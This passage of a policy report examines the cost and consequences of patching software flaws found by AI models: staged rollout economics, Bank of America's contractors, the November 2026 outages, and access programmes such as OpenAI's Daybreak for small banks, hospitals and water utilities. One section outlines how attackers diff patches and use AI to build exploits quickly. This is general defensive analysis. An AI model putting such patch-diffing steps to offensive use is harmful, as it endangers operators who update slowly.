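| Test for a week, then install | $100,000 | $15,000 | $115,000 |
| Install everywhere today, untested | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Install on 5% today and the rest tomorrow | $14,000 | $22,000 | $36,000 |

Installing a fix in stages is much better than waiting a week, and waiting a week is slightly better than installing the fix untested. A filter that stopped 80% of attacks would reduce the cost of waiting to $35,000, so a bank that can't install in stages should consider one.

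The ranking of the options changes once attackers start using the flaw. If the chance of a break-in within the week rises to 5%, waiting costs about $1,015,000, installing in stages $165,000 and installing everywhere today $150,000. Waiting costs more than installing the fix untested once the weekly chance exceeds about 0.7%.

Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, and the example leaves out customers' own losses. It still suggests that operators of most systems should install fixes in stages by default and skip the first stage only when an attack is likely within days. Such cases become more common as exploits become easier to develop.

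### Bank of America's contractors

Moynihan told CNBC on 14 October that Bank of America had taken on 1,000 contractors in the second quarter to join the 3,000 people already working on patching, and that the contractors were still there. He said the work covered both the bank's own code and its suppliers' code. Slashdot's *Bank of America Hired 1,000 Contractors to Patch Software Flaws* (2026) quotes the interview.

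Reports differ on the cost. On the same day, Moynihan told analysts that the bank had spent a "couple hundred million plus" in the third quarter, but this included work on anti-money-laundering rules, over which regulators had just penalised the bank. He did not say how much went to each, according to CBINEWS's *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工* (2026), a Chinese report on the call. Slashdot's own summary attributed hundreds of millions of dollars to patching alone. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Bank of America had to hire 1,000 contractors to patch software flaws*, gave a looser figure of more than a hundred million.

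At the $1,200 a day assumed earlier for an expert, 1,000 contractors working 65 days in a quarter would cost roughly $78 million. That fits within Moynihan's total, but the bank may pay quite different rates, and the estimate excludes its own staff's time.

### The outages of November 2026

From 12 November, a series of outages hit the United States. Microsoft 365 email failed for millions of people, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights nationwide, and Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay went down. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and the classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, also had problems.

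The Washington Sun reported that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that rushed patches for AI-found flaws had caused outages. The paper cited three unnamed people who knew about the conversations. A congressional official told the paper that organisations were installing more patches at once "than the system was designed for", according to Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026).

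JPMorgan publicly blamed software bugs, and the NSA blamed "scheduled routine maintenance". Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said organisations were "pushing new technology on top of really old computer systems". Tangermann (2026) reports in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* that Mullin was 98% certain there had been no cyberattack. Stanciuc, citing The Wall Street Journal, wrote that none of the affected organisations has called its outage an attack and that most blamed upgrades that went wrong.

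In *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), the fact-checking site Crosscheck rated the Sun's main claim misleading because the official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradicted it. "Contradicted" is too strong for JPMorgan and the NSA, because a rushed patch can introduce a software bug and installing patches is a normal part of maintenance. But neither organisation publicly confirmed the Sun's account, and Crosscheck had good reason to call the wider claim about the cause unproven.

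Better evidence about the banks came later, on 24 November, when Moynihan publicly attributed recent banking glitches to AI-related security patching, according to *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026). Moynihan runs one of the affected banks and spoke under his own name, although he has less direct knowledge of what failed at JPMorgan or Wells Fargo.

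Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also linked the banking and NSA outages to botched patches. Warner's office may have relied on the same private conversations as the Sun's sources, so this may not be independent confirmation.

| Outage | Public explanation | Evidence that patches for AI-found flaws caused it |
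|---|---|---|
| Banks | JPMorgan blamed software bugs | Fairly strong for Bank of America, weaker for the others |
| NSA network | Scheduled routine maintenance | Warner's office and unnamed sources, without technical details |
| FAA, Microsoft and Apple | Most affected organisations blamed failed upgrades | Not established, because an upgrade need not contain security fixes |

Administration officials also said the outages were not connected. Several organisations could still have made similar mistakes in the same week because all of them were patching quickly. Confirming this would require each organisation to publish which change failed, why it was urgent and which tests staff skipped.

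### How long the extra work will last

Moynihan expects repair costs to fall and the bank to eventually stop needing the contractors. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, told Forlini that the number of fixes should peak and then decline as companies repair the underlying problems. He compared the disruption to closing a bridge to mend a crack. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, expects more advanced models to keep finding more flaws.

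A bank that has fixed the flaws today's models can find should have less to do until a stronger model arrives, when the work may rise again. Old flaws will become scarcer, but the bank writes new code every week, which can contain new flaws. It makes sense to use contractors for the current backlog and to spend permanently on automated tests, an accurate list of systems and the ability to undo a change quickly, since these will also help with the next surge.

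### Patches written by AI

AI models can write repairs as well as find flaws. Anthropic says companies using its Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, but it did not publish how long the same repairs would have taken without the product or how many caused new problems. One of the patches suggested to the curl project would have created a vulnerability.

Writing patches faster also shortens only part of the process. If a programmer needs two days to write a patch and the bank needs eight more to test and install it, a model that writes the patch instantly cuts the total only from ten days to eight. Unless the bank adds testers, patches will wait longer to be tested.

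Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that a model may fix a flaw without accounting for what else the fix will break. The person approving the patch often sees only the recommendation, not the other systems it affects. This plausibly explains some failures, but it is not publicly known whether people or AI models wrote the patches that failed in November.

A bank should test an AI-written patch at least as thoroughly as any other. The patch should change as little as possible, and the reviewer needs to see which programs use the changed code. A model can list those programs and write tests for them. It is safer to have the model write the tests before it sees the patch, so that they check what the service should do and not just what the new code does.

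### Who pays

Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, complained that relying on AI companies for cyber defence is like "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists". He made the remark at a November event, soon after the bank's outage, and the Financial Times reported it on 6 December, according to Wisevoter's *JPMorgan's Dimon Likens AI Protection to Arsonist's Extinguisher* (2026). Executives at two other large banks told the newspaper they shared his resentment.

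Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that the company had taken "pro-safety and commercially costly" steps, such as delaying the release of Mythos to allow more work on defence. JPMorgan benefited from that delay as one of Glasswing's launch partners. But Anthropic still has a conflict of interest, because it develops models that make attacks cheaper, warns of the danger and sells one of the main remedies.

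The comparison with arson is unfair in one respect, because the flaws were already there. Neely (2026) points out in *Bank of America prices AI-exposed technical debt* that many had gone unnoticed for years or decades in the systems of banks and their suppliers. AI companies made the flaws easier to find and exploit, so banks have to repair them sooner and all at once.

Most of the money spent on this work probably goes to people rather than AI companies. In the budget for a mid-sized bank, the model accounted for about a quarter of the cost of searching for flaws, which excludes checking and fixing them. At $78 million every three months, 1,000 contractors would cost $156 million in the second half of 2026, more than half of the $250–300 million that Moynihan expects AI projects to earn Bank of America this year.

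One bank chief executive told the Financial Times that the bank had switched to cheaper models for almost everything except work on the weaknesses that leading AI companies had exposed. The bank may be able to save money there too, because Cloudflare found that other models caught a fair number of the same bugs as Mythos Preview. A bank could search with a cheaper model first and pay for a restricted model only where the restricted model finds more.

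The cost of replacing encryption, a whole method of protecting data, is separate from the cost of repairing mistakes in individual programs. Boston Consulting Group estimates that banks worldwide would spend about $12 billion on an orderly move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and $25 billion if they had to hurry. Regulators have set a deadline of 2035, or 2031 for the most important systems, but recent AI discoveries about cryptography may force banks to move faster.

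News reports sometimes mix the cost of fixing flaws with the cost of encryption work. *纵火者来卖灭火器！银行业怒斥AI巨头* (董, 2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times story, says an executive at a large US bank expected updating systems to cost more than the bank had promised to save with AI. That forecast appears alongside the encryption estimates and may include them, so it is weak evidence about the cost of fixing flaws.

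When a bank buys software, the contract largely determines who pays. Neely warns that customers with older contracts may have to bear costs they thought were the supplier's. A bank renewing a contract should ask for a deadline for patching serious flaws, a description of the supplier's tests and a way to return to the previous version. The contract should also state who pays if a patch causes an outage, and who pays for extra protection while the bank waits for a patch.

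## How early access for large firms affects smaller organisations

Few community banks, rural hospitals or town water systems have access to a restricted model or employ programmers who could use one. Early access for large firms still affects them, because they run much of the same software and face many of the same attackers. When a large firm gets a flaw in that software fixed, everyone who installs the update benefits. But attackers can also learn about the flaw from the update, and they may turn to small organisations if large ones become harder to break into. Large firms may also hire the security staff that small ones need.

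### How a fix reaches a small organisation

How much a small bank gains from a fix depends on who has to install it. The bank's core processor, the supplier that keeps its accounts, usually runs the software on its own computers, so a patch installed there protects every bank the supplier serves, even those that never hear about the flaw. Browsers and office computers can update themselves, so many Firefox users received Mozilla's 271 fixes without doing anything. But somebody usually has to update a firewall by hand, and an old hospital scanner may never get a patch.

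Dortch (2026) points out in *Community Bank AI Security Readiness Guide* that large banks have their own software teams, while community banks depend more heavily on suppliers. Dortch wrote the guide for the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), which represents small US banks. Relying on suppliers saves a small bank work, but if a supplier is slow to report a flaw, the bank may not have time to protect its own network.

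Other companies played a part in 55% of breaches at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers the year to October 2025. That figure includes attacks through flaws in products the victim had bought. Better security at suppliers could therefore help small organisations a great deal.

### How attackers work backwards from a patch

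Attackers start by comparing the program before and after the update. If the code is open source, they can read the changed lines. For compiled software, they use tools that match the functions in the two versions and list the ones that differ. They then work out what input the old version handled wrongly, write an exploit and test it on an unpatched copy. Finally, they scan the internet for machines that still run the old version.

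AI can speed up most of these steps. A person would need a long time to sort through a monthly update that fixes 1,400 flaws, but a model can search it for the few changes that matter most. Mythos Preview far outdid its predecessor in Anthropic's test on known Firefox flaws, which resembles what an attacker does after a patch comes out. Keeping the details of a flaw quiet therefore gives users only a little extra time.

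### When a patch leads to more attacks

In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 small organisations run a program with a flaw that is not publicly known. A few attackers know about the flaw or will find it, and they would attack 20 of the organisations (2%). A large firm with early access then finds the flaw, and the program's maker publishes a patch.

Let u be the share of organisations that update before attackers reach them. If attackers hit 10% of the others, the number of attacks is

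1,000 × (1 − u) × 0.10

If 30% update in time, there are 70 attacks, 50 more than if nobody had found the flaw. If 80% do, there are 20, the same as if nobody had found it. If 90% do, there are 10.

More generally, if attackers would hit a share p of organisations through the unknown flaw and a share q of the unpatched ones after publication, the patch reduces attacks only if

u > 1 − p/q

Suppose AI makes it easier to attack unpatched organisations, so that q rises from 10% to 20%. More than 90% of organisations would then have to update in time. But if AI also helps attackers find unknown flaws, and p doubles to 4%, the threshold falls back to 80%. Better AI therefore makes publishing a patch riskier only if it helps attackers more with known flaws than with unknown ones.

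The example is too pessimistic in two ways. First, it includes the 20 attacks only once, although attackers can keep using an unknown flaw for years. The flaws in Ablon's study stayed publicly unknown for 6.9 years on average. At 20 attacks a year, an unknown flaw would lead to 80 attacks in four years, more than the 70 that follow the patch when few organisations update. Second, somebody else would probably have found and published the flaw eventually, so slow organisations would still have faced the 70 attacks, but later.

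Most patches also lead to no known attacks. For 2026, VulnCheck counted about 73 public disclosures for every flaw attackers are known to have used. The example describes one of the few flaws that attackers use.

### How quickly organisations update

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of software flaws that attackers are known to use. The best recent figures on how quickly these flaws are fixed come from Verizon, which examined 527 million records of them on organisations' machines in 2025. A week after detection, 60–70% were still unfixed. After four weeks, 35% were, and the share eventually levelled off at 9%.

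The table puts these shares into the example, treating each record as one organisation and assuming that all the attacks come at once.

| When the attacks come | Still unpatched | Attacks on 1,000 organisations |
|---|---|---|
| After 7 days | 60–70% | 60–70 |
| After 28 days | 35% | 35 |
| After updating has levelled off | 9% | 9 |
| No patch, flaw still unknown | 100% | 20 |

With these numbers, the patch reduces attacks only if attackers wait well over four weeks.

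The true position may be worse, because an attacker may need only one unpatched machine. In 2025, organisations patched every affected machine for only 26% of the listed flaws, down from 38% the year before. If only 26% of the 1,000 organisations were fully patched when the attacks came, there would be 74 attacks. Organisations also have the most reason to fix the listed flaws, so they may take longer to fix others.

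These figures cover organisations of all sizes, but they come from software that scans networks for flaws, so they leave out organisations without a scanner, which are probably mostly small. A dental practice whose ten computers update themselves may well fix flaws faster than a large bank, while a water plant that cannot stop its pumps is probably slower.

Updating also slowed in 2025. The share of listed flaws still open after four weeks rose from 27% to 35%, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The median organisation had 16 of these flaws to fix, up from 11, and Verizon mainly blames this extra volume for the slowdown. Access programmes add to the volume, so they can delay other patches, including ones for flaws that criminals already use.

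### How soon attacks begin

Specialists who advise operators think attackers have become much faster. Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), which warns its members about attacks. In April the water industry's centre, WaterISAC, reported in *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in attacks was falling from weeks to hours or days. The estimate came from an emergency briefing that security experts wrote in a few days, so it is an informed judgement, not a measurement.

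ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) similarly reports Verizon's finding that attackers now need hours for what used to take months. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* notes that attackers increasingly exploit flaws before a patch exists. Other attackers can still learn about such a flaw from its patch, but the patch also gives victims their first proper protection.

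If attacks begin within hours, only organisations whose software updates automatically or is updated by a supplier will be ready. But attacks on a flaw usually continue after the first one. Of 991 listed flaws that attackers had used in the past year, nearly half were in use almost every day, and four fifths of those dated from before 2024. An organisation that takes two months to update therefore still avoids many attacks.

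Organisations that never update are already open to attack through many old flaws, so one more published flaw adds little to their risk. The extra risk from a new patch falls mostly on organisations that update slowly.

It is less clear whether AI caused the recent rise in attacks. Attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of the breaches Verizon studied, up from 20% a year earlier. Verizon attributed this more to slow patching than to AI, but expected AI to make it worse, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. Attackers were already using AI, mostly for well-known methods. Less than 2.5% of the malware they wrote with AI's help used rare techniques.

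All of this data predates Mythos Preview. Tests since then show that newer models are far better at writing exploits, so attacks have probably sped up further. But the evidence for 2026 is mainly these tests and experts' warnings.

### Whether attackers turn to weaker targets

If large banks fix their flaws, criminals might attack more small banks instead. Suppose a gang breaks into 10 large firms and 90 small ones a year, and better security makes it give up on eight of the large firms. If it breaks into eight more small firms instead, the number of small firms it breaks into rises by 9%. If breaking into a large firm takes as much work as breaking into five small ones, the gang could break into 40 more small firms, a rise of 44%. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the effect depends on how attackers use the time they save.

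Ransomware is software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Verizon found that about 96% of ransomware victims whose size was known had fewer than 1,000 employees. This figure doesn't show that attackers prefer small firms, because well over 96% of all firms are that small. It is even weaker evidence that attackers have shifted from large firms to smaller ones.

Many ransomware gangs try to break into as many organisations as they can, regardless of size, and get in wherever they find a stolen password or an unpatched device. If large firms improve their defences, small firms would make up a larger share of these gangs' victims, but the number of attacks on small firms need not rise, because the gangs were already targeting them. Gangs that study each target before they attack are more likely to switch to smaller firms.

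Being small does not protect water systems from attack. *Written Testimony of Nicole Tisdale* (2026), a statement to a US House committee, describes how the Chinese state hacking group Volt Typhoon spent at least nine months undetected in the network of a water facility in Littleton, Massachusetts. In January 2024, hackers linked to Russia made water tanks overflow in Muleshoe, Texas, a town of fewer than 5,500 people.

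But these attacks happened before any access programme existed, so the programmes cannot have caused them by making large firms more secure. Ransomware hit the water plant in Minot, North Dakota, in early April 2026, when Glasswing was just starting. Staff ran the plant by hand for several hours.

There is no good evidence yet that early access for large firms has pushed attackers towards small organisations, although this remains plausible for some criminals. The American Water Works Association reported attacks on several US water systems in August, shortly after US officials warned of possible attacks by groups linked to Iran. Groups with political aims choose water systems because attacking them can cause alarm, and may not care how well banks protect themselves.

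### Competition for staff

Other employers cannot hire Bank of America's 1,000 contractors while they are working for the bank. American Banker's *'Knock on wood'* predicted that banks would hire more cybersecurity experts in response to Mythos. Small organisations already had trouble competing for staff. Cybersecurity jobs in rural areas take about 70% longer to fill than other IT jobs, and security tools cost three to five times as much per person in small communities as in large ones, according to Tisdale.

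Suppose a small bank spends $12,000 a year on ten days of an outside expert's time, at $1,200 a day. If demand from large banks raises the rate by 25%, the same money pays for eight days. The bank could lose a fifth of its expert help even though its budget and risk haven't changed.

It is unclear whether prices have risen this much. The effect should also vary between industries. A contractor who tests patches at a large bank may have little to offer a water company, which needs people who understand its pumps and controllers. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* notes a shortage of such workers. The shortage in water has other causes. According to Tisdale, 57% of rural water operators plan to retire within ten years.

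Large banks may also help small ones by putting pressure on software suppliers. American Banker expected large banks to demand better security from these companies. If a large bank persuades a supplier to patch faster, the supplier's smaller customers benefit too.

### What small operators asked for

Small banks' most specific complaints concern suppliers. Community bank executives want regulatory standards that account for the extra risk their suppliers bring, according to *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026). When a supplier adds AI to a product a bank already uses, the bank takes on the risk without choosing the model or being able to examine it properly, ICBA told the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. A single small bank has little power to demand changes, because losing its business would barely affect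 a large supplier.

ICBA also approached Glasswing members in April to raise community banks' concerns. In June, after an executive order recognised community banks as part of critical infrastructure, ICBA (2026) said it hoped for equitable access to the US government's AI security resources. *The banking industry is not ready for a world of AI-boosted hackers*, an opinion piece in American Banker, put more emphasis on findings, arguing that the flaws Mythos finds should be shared with small banks quickly, through the financial industry's information-sharing centre, and in enough detail to act on.

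Government support was shrinking at the same time. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the US Treasury in June that CISA had lost almost a third of its staff. CISA scans banks' internet-facing systems for flaws, which particularly helps banks that have nobody to do it. Warren also complained that the Treasury had responded to Mythos only by meeting the heads of big banks and asking Anthropic for access. Pape (2026) reports in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* that US regulators had set no formal expectations for banks on AI and patching by the end of May, while the European Central Bank had told banks to patch faster.

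ICBA joined trade associations from energy, health care and other industries in asking for broader help: faster information sharing, investment in the CVE system, more trained staff and fewer overlapping reporting rules (ICBA, *Leading American Trade Associations Urge Federal Action to Address AI-Enabled Cyber Risk*, 2026).

Hospitals have extra difficulty installing updates because the machine that needs one may be treating a patient. A hospital with only one scanner has to postpone scans or send patients elsewhere while staff update it. Denise Anderson, who runs the health sector's information-sharing centre, told hospitals to patch faster and plan how to take devices offline for updates. Health-ISAC's *Mythos-Like AI Tools Raising Healthcare Cyber Stakes* also quotes a warning that the biggest risks come from outside suppliers and old systems.

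In January, before Mythos Preview appeared, the American Hospital Association backed a bill on cybersecurity for rural hospitals (AHA, 2026). In June, its cybersecurity adviser, John Riggi, said he expected AI to speed up attacks "within months, not years" (Periop Leader, 2026).

Water systems are the worst placed to act on newly found flaws. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, and more than 91% of them serve fewer than 10,000 people. Tisdale told Congress that in most rural systems, a single operator treats the water, drives, reads the meters and answers the phone. That operator may not have time to read a security warning, let alone check a list of flaws from a model. Some rural utilities also lack the broadband to receive alerts and patches promptly.

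Federal grants often do not reach these systems. Under one large cybersecurity programme, which Tisdale helped design at the White House, a town must contribute its own money first and wait for the government to repay the rest. Applications also compete with those from other services, such as transport and schools, and towns with professional grant writers have an advantage.

Water associations asked for fairly basic help. AWWA supported measures in a Senate bill to pay for cybersecurity training, give rural systems technical assistance and encourage utilities to join WaterISAC. NAWC (2026), which represents private water companies, wanted uniform standards. More than 90% of its members have comprehensive security plans, but it warned that many other utilities lack even basic protection.

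A small operator also needs an inventory of its equipment, since it cannot update a controller it does not know it has. Compiling one takes staff time but does not require advanced AI. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* describes a pilot that required utilities to fill in worksheets about their equipment before they could complete the training.

Most of these requests would make sense even if Mythos did not exist. OpenAI acknowledged in April that many smaller hospitals and water utilities could not operate such models directly. Without more staff or better suppliers, access would mostly give them longer lists of flaws to fix.

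### Whether fixing popular software first protects the most people

When criticised for favouring large firms, AI companies can reasonably reply that fixing the most widely used software first protects the most people. If a fix for a common operating system reached 70% of the roughly 50,000 community water systems, it would protect 35,000 of them. No access programme could vet and train that many small utilities within a few months.

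It also makes sense to help the largest operators early. A 2024 survey by the US Environmental Protection Agency, which Tisdale cites, found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97 drinking water systems that together served 26 million people. That is an average of 268,000 people each, so repairing one of these systems protects far more people than repairing a typical rural one.

The reply is weaker where software does not update itself, because a fix protects only the users who install it in time. Suppose one product has 10 million users and 30% of them update before attackers exploit the flaw, while another has 4 million users and 95% update in time. Fixing the first product protects 3 million users and leaves 7 million exposed to attacks based on the patch. Fixing the second protects 3.8 million and leaves 200,000 exposed. A company choosing which software to search first should therefore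 consider how updates reach users, as well as how many users there are.

Even perfect patching would stop only some attacks on small organisations. Verizon found that attackers first got in through a software flaw in 26% of breaches at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, through stolen passwords in 13% and through deceptive messages in 9%. The share involving software flaws may rise as AI makes exploits easier to develop, but a small bank would still need to protect its passwords and train its staff to spot deceptive messages.

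The reply is weakest for specialised equipment. The August attacks on water systems targeted internet-connected devices such as controllers. A controller used only in small towns will never rank high on a list ordered by number of users, and few people have searched its code for flaws. Even if its maker fixes a flaw, a town with one operator may not install the update for months. Until then, it is usually safer to disconnect the controller from the internet.

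## Getting the tools to smaller organisations

A small operator that cannot search for flaws itself can get help in five main ways, which differ mostly in how much work they leave for its own staff.

| Form of help | What the organisation receives | What it still has to do | Who pays | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised access | Credits, training and some hands-on support | Choose what to search, check the findings, install fixes | The AI company, until the credits run out | Nobody has time to use the credits |
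| Access through a supplier | Safer products, or findings that a specialist has checked | Agree what the supplier may touch, install fixes | The customer, through the supplier's fees | An attacker breaks into the supplier and reaches its customers |
| Public scanning product | A list of flaws and suggested patches for its own code | Check, test and install the patches | The customer | The organisation owns hardly any code |
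| Open-weight model | A model it can keep and run itself | Everything, including running the model | The organisation, in hardware and staff time | False alarms use up the staff's time |
| Shared service | Warnings, advice and sometimes scanning | Read the advice and act on it | Members, governments or both | Funding stops, or the advice is too general |

### OpenAI's $1 billion

OpenAI's Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, announced on 3 September 2026, is worth ten times the usage credits Anthropic promised to Glasswing's members. Its American part, Daybreak for America, gives priority to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers. OpenAI wants them to use the whole amount within six months of the announcement.

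OpenAI has not said how the money divides between credits, training and support. Its announcement says in one place that the $1 billion covers all three and in another that it covers only subsidised access. The programme's web page, OpenAI's *Daybreak*, advertises "$1 billion in Daybreak credits". Most of the sum is therefore probably credit for OpenAI's own models, and providing that credit may cost the company much less than its face value. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* pointed out that OpenAI also hasn't explained how large a discount the sum represents.

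Small organisations may struggle to use that much credit. About 2,000 organisations and workspaces had Daybreak access in September. The Next Web suggested judging the programme by how close that number gets to 20,000. Even then, each would have to use

$1,000,000,000 ÷ 20,000 = $50,000

in six months. That is about half the model cost in the mid-sized bank's budget, and the bank had 150 repositories to search. A town water system with no code of its own could hardly spend it. Unless far more organisations join, the larger ones will use most of the credit or much of it will go unspent.

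There are no public figures yet for how much credit organisations have used or how many flaws they have fixed with it. OpenAI's form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, states that applying does not guarantee eligibility, funding or any particular timeline.

OpenAI had already tried something similar on a small scale. In July, attackers with suspected links to Iran hit water utilities in at least 12 US states, often locking operators out of their networks, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Several utilities had to shut off water temporarily. OpenAI then offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, access and technical help. It says the recipients reviewed code and settings, wrote patches and confirmed fixes while the water kept running, but does not say how many took part or what they found.

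The subsidy also pays for a six-month pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which supports thousands of American public bodies, including utilities, hospitals and schools. An initial group gets access to the models, guided training and help checking findings and organising repairs. The Center for Internet Security (2026), the non-profit that runs MS-ISAC, plans to include organisations of different sizes and levels of experience and to publish guidance based on the results. Neither partner has said how many organisations will take part. The Next Web wrote that the pilot covers more than 40 states, but OpenAI gave a similar figure for a separate meeting of utility companies.

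If the guidance is specific enough, it could help more organisations than the pilot does. A town with one IT employee would benefit from knowing which findings other towns could safely ignore and how many hours each repair took.

A week after the announcement, OpenAI added a discount for government bodies at every level. Verified bodies pay half price for Daybreak Blue, the tier for common defensive work, from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). Daybreak Red, for writing exploits and testing attacks, stays at full price. A town that runs its own waterworks can probably get the discount, but a private water company cannot.

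Even discounted use can produce an unexpectedly large bill. Forrester's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model* reports that customers commonly use up a subscription budget in one day. It cites a Deloitte guide in which the telecommunications company AT&T more than tripled its daily use of AI within months, from 8 billion tokens to 27 billion, although the cost per task fell by 90%. A small organisation should set a spending limit before its first search and make sure someone is alerted when the limit is near.

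### Help through suppliers

Many small organisations already pay another company to look after their computers, and may be able to get the tools through it. By September, OpenAI's partners had put its cyber models into more than 35 products and services. The partners include makers of security products, such as Fortinet and Sophos, and consultancies, such as Accenture and PwC. The security products are more likely to reach small organisations. A small town, for example, may well have a Fortinet firewall but is unlikely to hire Accenture.

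The partner keeps control of the model and uses it on the customer's behalf, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). The partner and customer agree on what the partner may test, and the partner's specialists review the findings before anyone acts on them. The customer therefore doesn't need its own access to the model or have to tell real flaws from false alarms. It still has to approve changes and find a time to install them.

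As with controller makers, this works best when the supplier uses the model on its own product, because the town then only has to install an update.

Managed service providers, companies that run other organisations' computers, have a harder job because they work on systems they do not own. In *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models*, Ticong (2026) advises these providers to write into each contract which systems they may test and who can authorise risky steps, and to keep records of what the model did. A provider without penetration testers should bring in a specialist rather than use Daybreak Red as a shortcut into that work.

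Providers are also attractive targets because they can control their customers' machines remotely. According to TechInformed, misuse of remote-control tools made up 26% of detections in a 2026 report by the security firm Guardz. OpenAI's plan to reach small operators through providers therefore makes the providers' security more important.

Suppose 200 utilities run their own networks and each has a 1% chance of a serious break-in within a year. On average, two will be hit. If a single provider runs all 200 networks and has the same 1% chance of a break-in that spreads to its customers, the average is still two, but when a break-in happens, all 200 are hit at once. Neighbouring utilities then cannot lend each other staff, and the provider cannot help everyone on the same day. A good provider should be much harder to break into than a single utility, so the arrangement may well be worthwhile.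 Each utility should still ask whether the provider can reach its pumps remotely, and keep that connection closed except when the provider needs it.

### Public products and open-weight models

An organisation with its own programmers can buy a scanner without joining an access programme. Anthropic released Claude Security, its code-scanning product, in the spring for customers on its Enterprise plan. The customer has to test and install the patches the scanner suggests.

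Anthropic also gives qualifying customers' security teams the tools that it and Glasswing's members built. Besides the threat-model tool mentioned earlier, these include written instructions for common tasks and a harness that maps the code, sends out agents, sorts the findings and writes reports. Anthropic designed the package to get good results from public models with little setup. A ready-made harness could save the mid-sized bank much of the $96,000 it budgeted for a harness and test copies, though the bank would still have to build the copies.

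These tools do much less for an organisation that mainly runs other companies' software. A water utility may own a few scripts and the programs its engineers wrote for its controllers, but Claude Security cannot give it a patch for the controllers themselves.

Open-weight models let an organisation keep sensitive code on its own computers. They are improving quickly, and Axios reported in September that this progress was raising fears of AI-enabled attacks. The tests described earlier suggest that defenders could use open-weight models to check a program one function at a time, but do not suggest that these models could replace a restricted model to search a whole system.

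Open-weight models are often free to download, but running a search with one costs money. The price of renting a suitable computer depends on the size of the model. Assuming it is $20 an hour, a ten-hour search costs $200, compared with about $470 for an average search with Mythos 5.2 at Tenable's rate of use. The $270 saving disappears if the open-weight model raises one more false alarm than Mythos, because checking it takes about $400 worth of an expert's time. The false alarms in Fort's tests suggest this is a realistic problem.

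An open-weight model can still be the best choice for an organisation with spare staff and confidential data it cannot send outside. Most small operators would do better to let a supplier or an industry body run one for them, so that a single team maintains the model and learns which of its warnings to ignore.

### Shared services and the infrastructure alliance

In the United States, the National Council of ISACs coordinates the industry information-sharing centres and brings together 28 organisations. A centre may know which flaw attackers are using against similar operators that week, so its warnings can help a small operator decide which of 20 urgent updates to install first. The operator still needs someone to read the warnings and install the updates.

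Shared services can also lose their funding. In 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ended its agreement to support MS-ISAC and offered local governments grants, free tools and direct help instead, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot*. CISA's staff cuts may leave small operators with less help acting on what its free scans find. The White House and the state of Texas are starting a pilot, Project Watershed 250, for water utilities in Texas.

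The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, launched in February 2026, mainly serves larger companies. Its founders include JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T and Berkshire Hathaway Energy. According to Cybersecurity Dive, its leaders want to select members with the resources to contribute to its projects, but they also plan to consult small utilities. Ben Flatgard, its chairman, said these utilities may know less about cybersecurity but are "really good at responding to crises".

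In July, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, began contacting other companies about joining an expanded alliance to share information about AI risks and safeguards and to coordinate with regulators. The outreach covered more than 40 companies and included chief executives of regional lenders, according to Private Banker International. A regional bank might therefore get in, but a town waterworks almost certainly would not. In a separate project, banks are testing AI models for weaknesses, according to InvestmentNews' *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking* (2026).

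In November the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (2026) added chief executives from six more sectors, including chemicals and commercial facilities. It has not announced a service that would search small operators' systems.

Smaller firms can still gain from the alliance's planning. It wants to work out which technologies several industries depend on, and how companies should respond when a natural disaster and a cyberattack hit the same region at once. It is considering regional trials that could include water plants and health clinics. After the November outages, Geller (2026) reported in *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery* that the alliance had also advised chief executives to decide which assets matter most and to test their response and recovery. A small utility can follow that advice without joining the alliance.

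Errol Weiss, the chief security officer of the health industry's information-sharing centre, warned that the alliance could confuse operators if it duplicated or bypassed the existing centres. The risk is greatest for small organisations, which may have only one person to read warnings from several sources.

### Help outside the United States

OpenAI intended to extend Frontline Defenders to partner countries within weeks of the American launch. On 23 September it offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government to protect civilian infrastructure. Ukrainian teams will get tools for finding flaws and for writing and testing fixes. The national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospitals and energy companies.

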